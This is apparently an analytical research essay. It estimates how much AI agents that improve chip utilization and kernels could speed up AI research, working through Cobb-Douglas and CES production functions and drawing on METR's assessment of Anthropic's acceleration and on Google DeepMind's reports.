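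Engineers sometimes choose model designs that reopen the gap between a chip's actual and peak performance, because they save more overall. Mixtures of experts, for instance, use less of each chip's capacity than dense models but need far less arithmetic for the same quality. Agents can recover only the part of the gap that comes from poor code.

### Working to keep utilization from falling

If chips and models keep changing, a fleet that nobody tunes becomes less efficient. Meta (2026) divides its efficiency work into "offense" (finding new optimizations) and "defense" (catching changes that slow down software already in production). Agents help with both, and Meta estimates that they can cut diagnosis from about 10 hours of manual work to about 30 minutes. The program has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but Meta doesn't report how much came from offense and how much from defense.

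Google's fleet had the kind of losses that defense has to make up. Programs that run models on large batches of stored data used to fit on single chips. When the models outgrew one chip, engineers had to split them, and reading the parameters became slower. Mixture-of-experts models added more waiting. For several months, these programs spent a smaller share of their time making progress, although nobody had made the code worse.

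This reply is the best argument that systems work can affect growth. Suppose utilization would fall by a tenth each year without maintenance. A company whose peak rate grows 2.5-fold a year would then see its useful computing grow only 2.25-fold. Maintenance would keep growth at 2.5-fold for as long as utilization would otherwise have kept falling. After five years, the maintained fleet would do 1.7 times as much work as the unmaintained one.

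How much of this is due to agents depends on what people would have done without them. If engineers already hold utilization steady, agents save labor without changing the growth rate, but if utilization is falling, agents raise the growth rate until they have stopped the decline. Lin and colleagues at Nvidia argue that manual optimization can't keep up indefinitely with new chip features and more complex models. A single leading model may contain dozens of operations that need specialized kernels. Neither Nvidia nor Google has published how fast utilization would fall without this work, so the 10 percent in the example is a guess.

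### Putting new chips to use sooner

Even if agents never raise a chip's final utilization, they can help it reach that level sooner. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and agents make every new chip useful three months earlier, usable capacity is always three months further along the same curve. That makes it 2.5 to the power of 3/12, or about 1.26, times as high as it would otherwise be. This gain happens once, and capacity keeps growing at the same rate.

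The 1.26 figure assumes that a new chip does nothing until its software is ready, which is too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and AMD made one recommendation model run 1.5 times as fast as its direct port to AMD's chip, so the port already ran at two thirds of the final speed. In a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year, chips bought in the last six months make up 37 percent of the total. If every new chip runs at two thirds of its final speed for its first six months, cutting that period to three months would raise the fleet's output by only 6 percent.

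There is good evidence that agents speed up kernel development. Zhang and colleagues report that agents cut the time needed about tenfold. Together with much other engineering work, this brought AMD's MI350X to an average of 101 percent of the training speed of Nvidia's B200 across ten production models. AMD's starting point was poor in places. Its library for communication between chips was at first half as fast as Nvidia's, and ended up within 10 to 15 percent of it.

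Some of this work also carries over to the next chip, so the wait may keep getting shorter. Agents that had learned to avoid slow atomic additions on AMD's chips could apply the same idea to Meta's own accelerators, where it made some kernels about 10 times as fast. The engineers also replaced a long trial-and-error search for matrix multiplication settings with a formula that picks them in microseconds and reaches 93 percent of the search's performance. Adapting the formula to another chip mostly means changing a few constants, such as cache sizes. However, all ten models recommend content to users, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet published a full comparison for language models.

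The potential is larger for number formats. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread widely. If agents halved that wait for a format that doubles training speed, a company would train models twice as fast for up to two years, then lose its advantage as everyone else caught up. A lasting lead would require doing the same for every later format. Much of the delay probably has other causes, such as the time companies take to buy chips that support the format.

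Faster software support could have a growth effect if it changed which chips companies build. A chip designer who expects agents to write the software can choose a design that is faster but harder to program, and can replace it sooner. The peak rate might then grow faster. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Doing less work for the same result

The 100 percent ceiling applies only to utilization. A company can also change the calculation so that the same result takes less arithmetic, and there is no similarly simple limit on how far the arithmetic can be reduced.

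The example in Huang and colleagues' speed-of-light calculation shows how. It multiplies a 2 × 128 × 256 input by a 256 × 512 matrix and the result by a 512 × 64 matrix, which takes 83.9 million operations. The grouping of the multiplications doesn't affect the answer, so a program can multiply the two matrices together first, which takes 2 × 256 × 512 × 64, or 16.8 million operations. Multiplying the input by the resulting 256 × 64 matrix takes another 8.4 million, for a total of 25.2 million.

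In the original order, the shortest possible time on an H100 is 0.82 microseconds, set by the arithmetic. In the new order, the arithmetic would take only 0.25 microseconds, but moving the data still takes 0.49. A perfect kernel for the new order would therefore finish 1.7 times as fast, increasing effective compute, even though it would halve utilization by leaving the arithmetic units idle half of the time. Huang and colleagues also found an order that halves the arithmetic in DeepSeek's version of attention.

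Reordering is systems work because it leaves the answer the same apart from rounding, so a harness can check the new program against the old one. A new learning algorithm or better training data also reduces the work per result, but researchers can check the improvement only by training the model again. This difference is a practical way to separate systems efficiency from algorithmic progress.

Researchers who measure AI progress draw the boundary elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts software and infrastructure as part of compute, and calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If training compute means the operations a run performs, a gain in utilization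 counts as more training compute, not as software progress. But a reordering that halves the arithmetic does count as software progress, even though a compiler could do it.

This may be why there seems to be no published estimate of how much past progress came from systems efficiency and how much from learning algorithms. The available figures still suggest that utilization played a small part. In the Epoch AI essay, which gives its author's views and not the organization's, the best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, the whole gain from raising utilization from 40 to 70 percent equals about three months of software progress. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, software progress at this rate would add up to a factor of almost a million, while raising utilization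 from 5 to 50 percent would have contributed a factor of 10.

The essay's author doubts that better algorithms alone explain the million, and credits much of it to better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Progress of this kind comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small improvements.

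The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM also grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations to 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Some of what looks like steady software progress may therefore come from using more compute. If so, a slowdown in chip supply would slow software progress too, and a one-time rise in utilization would give it a one-time boost.

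Work per result must also have a minimum, but current systems seem very far from it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup>. The estimate assumes that a future model takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, while a human brain uses about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore gain a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, and better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by another 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. Forethought calls this a rough note, and its figures could easily be wrong by several factors of ten. Yet even a factor of 1,000 would be far larger than the 2.5 that a company at 40 percent utilization could gain by reaching full utilization.

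Efficiency can keep growing at a steady or falling rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the research that AI systems can do with the same compute. He estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, just above the threshold of one, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The condition must hold indefinitely for the acceleration to last; if it holds only for a while, the rise in growth is temporary. Utilization of 40 percent can double only about 1.3 times before reaching 100 percent, so agents that improve kernels and schedules could contribute to a temporary rise, but lasting acceleration would have to come from reducing the work per result.

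## Would better use of chips loosen the compute limit on AI research?

Research on reducing the compute needed for each result uses chips, because researchers have to train models to test a new method. AI agents have greatly reduced the human labor involved. Anthropic reports that its researchers now spend almost no time writing the code and running the experiment, although the experiments still use compute.

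According to the compute bottleneck argument, if research needs both labor and experiments, and neither can replace much of the other, then automated labor speeds research up for a while but soon adds little because everyone is waiting for chips. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a team that works several times faster and can prepare and debug its runs in hours instead of days, but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test its ideas.

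Labor can replace some compute. Researchers with more time can test an idea on a smaller model, stop hopeless runs early, or think longer about which experiment to run. How soon compute becomes a bottleneck depends on how much of it labor can replace.

### Two formulas for research

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. The simplest one for research is the Cobb-Douglas function:

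research progress = L<sup>a</sup> × C<sup>1−a</sup>

L is labor and C is the compute available for experiments, both measured as multiples of today's level. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters. With *a* = 0.55, ten times the labor makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it 12.6 times as fast. Each added unit of labor speeds up research by less than the one before, but always by some amount.

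The second function has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ:

research progress = (a × L<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) × C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labor, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of labor to compute by σ percent. At σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and more labor alone cannot raise progress past a ceiling.

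At σ = 0.5, the CES function simplifies to

research progress = 1 ÷ (a/L + (1 − a)/C)

The compute limit on AI research has the same form as Amdahl's law. If a research project spends 55 percent of its time on people's work and 45 percent waiting for experiments, then cutting the people's work to zero still leaves 45 percent of the original time. The project can therefore go at most 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

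The table compares several elasticities, with weights fixed at 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. The last two columns show how much 1.75 times the compute would add, first with today's labor and then with ten times as much labor.

| Elasticity σ | Progress with 10× labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Gain from 1.75× compute, today's labor | Gain from 1.75× compute, after 10× labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
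| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5× | none | 1.29× | 1.29× |
| 0.8 | 3.0× | 24× | 1.27× | 1.38× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 1.24× | 1.62× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.14× | 1.75× |

An elasticity of 0.8 hardly limits anyone for now. At 0.2, even unlimited labor would speed research up by only about a fifth.

### What people think the numbers are

Ryan Greenblatt proposed weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and others have since borrowed them. He leans toward a Cobb-Douglas model and expects it to hold roughly for increases of up to about 30 times. He is less sure of the weights and finds a 0.7/0.3 split somewhat plausible in either direction. By labor he means the speed at which employees work, and making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many.

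Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. To double the rate of AI progress while training runs grow at their usual pace, algorithms must therefore improve 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. With his weights, that requires labor to be 5.3 times as fast.

Others have put the required speedup higher, which means giving compute more weight. The table lists four estimates. The weights for Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are calculated from the speedup in the first column, using a Cobb-Douglas production function and Greenblatt's two-thirds split.

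| Estimate | Labor speedup needed to double AI progress | Weight on compute | Research speedup from 1.75× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3× | 0.45 | 1.29× |
| Cotra | 4–9× | 0.50 | 1.32× |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads it | about 8× | 0.56 | 1.37× |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | about 40× | 0.75 | 1.52× |

The Cotra row comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR, simply assumed that labor and compute matter about equally. The Anthropic row is shaky because it relies on a staff survey. The median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let staff produce four times as much, and Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If the survey measured something looser than working speed, as Greenblatt suspects, the row's 0.75 doesn't describe anyone's real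 view.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as the price of compute changed relative to wages. Counting compute in the ordinary way gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make labor and compute easy substitutes and remove the bottleneck. Counting it by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the leading models gave an elasticity near zero, which would mean a hard bottleneck. Four companies over ten years are thin evidence either way, but the two results show that the main disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

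Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has published an estimate of a different elasticity, between coding and everything else a researcher does. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI agents. If coding and other research work were strong complements, with an elasticity under 0.5, that increase would imply that agents had made coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers now spent less than 17 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds both implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. His central estimate is that faster coding speeds up researchers' work as a whole by a factor of about 2.5, which some of his colleagues dispute. Because this elasticity compares two kinds of labor, it doesn't bear on whether labor can replace chips. For that question, Kwa uses Greenblatt's weights.

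### Labor that turns into compute

Labor and compute are separate inputs in all these formulas, and the bottleneck argument takes compute as given. But systems engineering is labor that produces effective compute, so the two are not separate. An agent that writes a faster kernel or shortens a restart adds to C.

If agents raised a company's utilization from 40 to 70 percent, its researchers would have 1.75 times the effective compute. With Greenblatt's weights, research would go 1.29 times as fast (1.75<sup>0.45</sup>). With his alternative weights, the speedup would be between 1.18 and 1.48. If compute alone holds research back, the speedup would be 1.75.

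A factor of 1.29 is respectable. Under the same weights, a company would have to make all its researchers work 1.58 times as fast to get the same gain. That is slightly more than the 1.55 times that Greenblatt guessed for the total speedup AI was giving Anthropic's staff when Mythos Preview appeared.

When labor and compute are complements, extra compute becomes more valuable as labor becomes more abundant, a point the bottleneck argument tends to leave out. In the table of elasticities, at an elasticity of 0.5, using chips 1.75 times as efficiently makes research 1.24 times as fast today and 1.62 times as fast once labor has grown tenfold. It also raises the limit on what unlimited labor can achieve from 2.2 to 3.9 times today's pace. The worse the compute bottleneck, the more a company gains by using its abundant labor to improve chip use instead of to produce more ideas.

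But better use of chips can raise the compute limit only once, since utilization can't pass 100 percent. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which alone multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 a year. The 1.29-fold gain from better utilization equals about half a year of that growth. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a fixed speedup yields less over time. Cotra makes this point about faster researchers, and it applies equally to better-used chips.

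### Where the freed chips go

Better use of chips would loosen the compute limit on research only if the extra compute went to researchers. A company may prefer to use it to serve customers or train its next model.

Suppose a company uses 30 percent of its chips for experiments, and better code lets the whole fleet do 1.75 times as much work. If experiments keep their 30 percent share, research goes 1.29 times as fast. If the company gives the entire gain to customers, research doesn't speed up. If it gives the entire gain to experiments, they get 3.5 times as much compute, and research goes 1.76 times as fast. How the company divides the gain matters more than the gain itself. A company without enough chips to serve its paying customers has an obvious reason to give them the gain.

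Using the gain for a larger training run is a middle case. It produces a better model, and Greenblatt attributes a third of all progress to larger runs, but researchers don't get their next results any sooner.

The largest savings in production so far, such as Meta's, came from finished programs, because research code changes too often to be worth tuning. Agents will therefore mostly free chips that serve customers or train finished designs, and someone has to decide to move those chips to research. At Google, software may already make some of these decisions. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of the compute used to develop new versions of Gemini.

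### Agents need chips, and some experiments have to wait

AI agents that do research also need chips. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had a week and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. At the prices companies paid in 2026, $22 would rent between three and eleven H100s for an hour. Thousands of agents working around the clock would take a noticeable share of the chips that researchers want for experiments.

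Kernel work itself is a minor cost here. The serious competition for chips comes from agents doing general research.

But taken to its limit, this objection helps the case for systems engineering. If AI did all the research labor, the company would divide one pool of compute between agents and experiments, and under Greenblatt's weights the best division would be 55 percent for agents and 45 percent for experiments. If engineers then got 1.75 times as much out of every chip, both inputs would grow 1.75-fold, and research would go the full 1.75 times as fast, even under Cobb-Douglas. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because running more agents in parallel is worth less than running the same agents faster. Research today is somewhere between this case and the one in which people do all the work.

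When each experiment is designed from the results of the last, ten one-week runs take ten weeks, however many other chips are idle. Better kernels, which raise MFU, shorten each run, so a 1.75-fold gain cuts the ten weeks to under six. Better scheduling only gives researchers more chips, which they can use to run more experiments side by side or to spread out each run, losing efficiency to communication. Greenblatt doubts that the difference between faster compute and more compute matters much. He may be right for companies with hundreds of unrelated ideas to test, but a single long chain of experiments gains only from faster runs.

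Checking results also takes time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and better use of chips wouldn't speed up that review.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on how fast research is moving inside a company where AI does much of the work. The evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. Since October 2025, scores on an internal index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models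 from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

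Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things that would help most here. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speedup, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety work.

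Doubling overall progress through labor alone would require a much more than twofold speedup of researchers. Cotra estimates that the required speedup was 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps 10 times now, because discoveries have become harder. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, 80 percent, is too high. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but the separate compute budget for experiments may have grown. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they have several times as many ideas to test, so it makes sense for the company to give them more chips. Once he counts those chips, AI's share falls below half.

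Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the arithmetic. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company raises research compute K-fold to match. With Greenblatt's weights, progress rises by a factor of K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup> = K, and labor gets 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained.

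The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from what a sensible company would do, without a record of what Anthropic did. He also assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, but taking chips from customers gets more expensive the more a company takes. He estimates that AI's share climbs back to 80 percent only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Interviews with staff offer some support for him. One researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

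The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. METR might have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments, because without AI there would have been no reason to run them.

In Tadepalli's account, researchers want several times more compute, and the next chip has to be taken from a paying customer. If so, the least disruptive way to supply that compute is systems engineering that gets more out of the chips they already have. None of the published figures separates research compute that Anthropic bought or reassigned from research compute gained through better code.

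### Google DeepMind on its own pace

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026, the month of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, DeepMind saw no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

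At the end of November, the lab's chief seemed to say otherwise. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true. AI might do a large part of the work while the pace stays on trend, if the work would otherwise have needed more people or if discoveries are getting harder. Still, an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and DeepMind has published no newer measurement that shows a change in the trend.

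Google's published savings from systems work, 0.7 percent from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and 1 percent from its block-size rule, were too small to show up in such an index. If both applied to every chip that Google's researchers use, research would speed up by less than 1 percent under Greenblatt's weights.

### Can anyone see the gains from systems work?

Public data don't yet show whether better use of chips has loosened the compute limit. The companies report total progress, and many combinations of faster researchers and better-used chips give the same total. Doubling AI progress would require labor to be 5.3 times as fast if research compute were unchanged, but only 3.3 times as fast if better code also gave researchers 1.75 times the effective compute. Both cases would look the same in an index of benchmark scores. Figures for individual stages of training might help distinguish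 them, but METR's public report gives none.

Even METR's exclusion of training compute leaves the question open. Getting more out of the same training chips would raise a company's measured growth in training compute if METR counted the operations performed, but not if it counted chips at their rated speed.

Direct tests of systems work have the reverse problem, because they isolate the skill but don't connect it to a company's research. Anthropic's test with the small training program is one example, and METR's better-designed *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is another. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as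 fast. The study is a pilot, and the 1.8 refers to human working time. To estimate the effect on research compute, a company would also need to know how much faster the scripts became and what share of its research chips run similar scripts.
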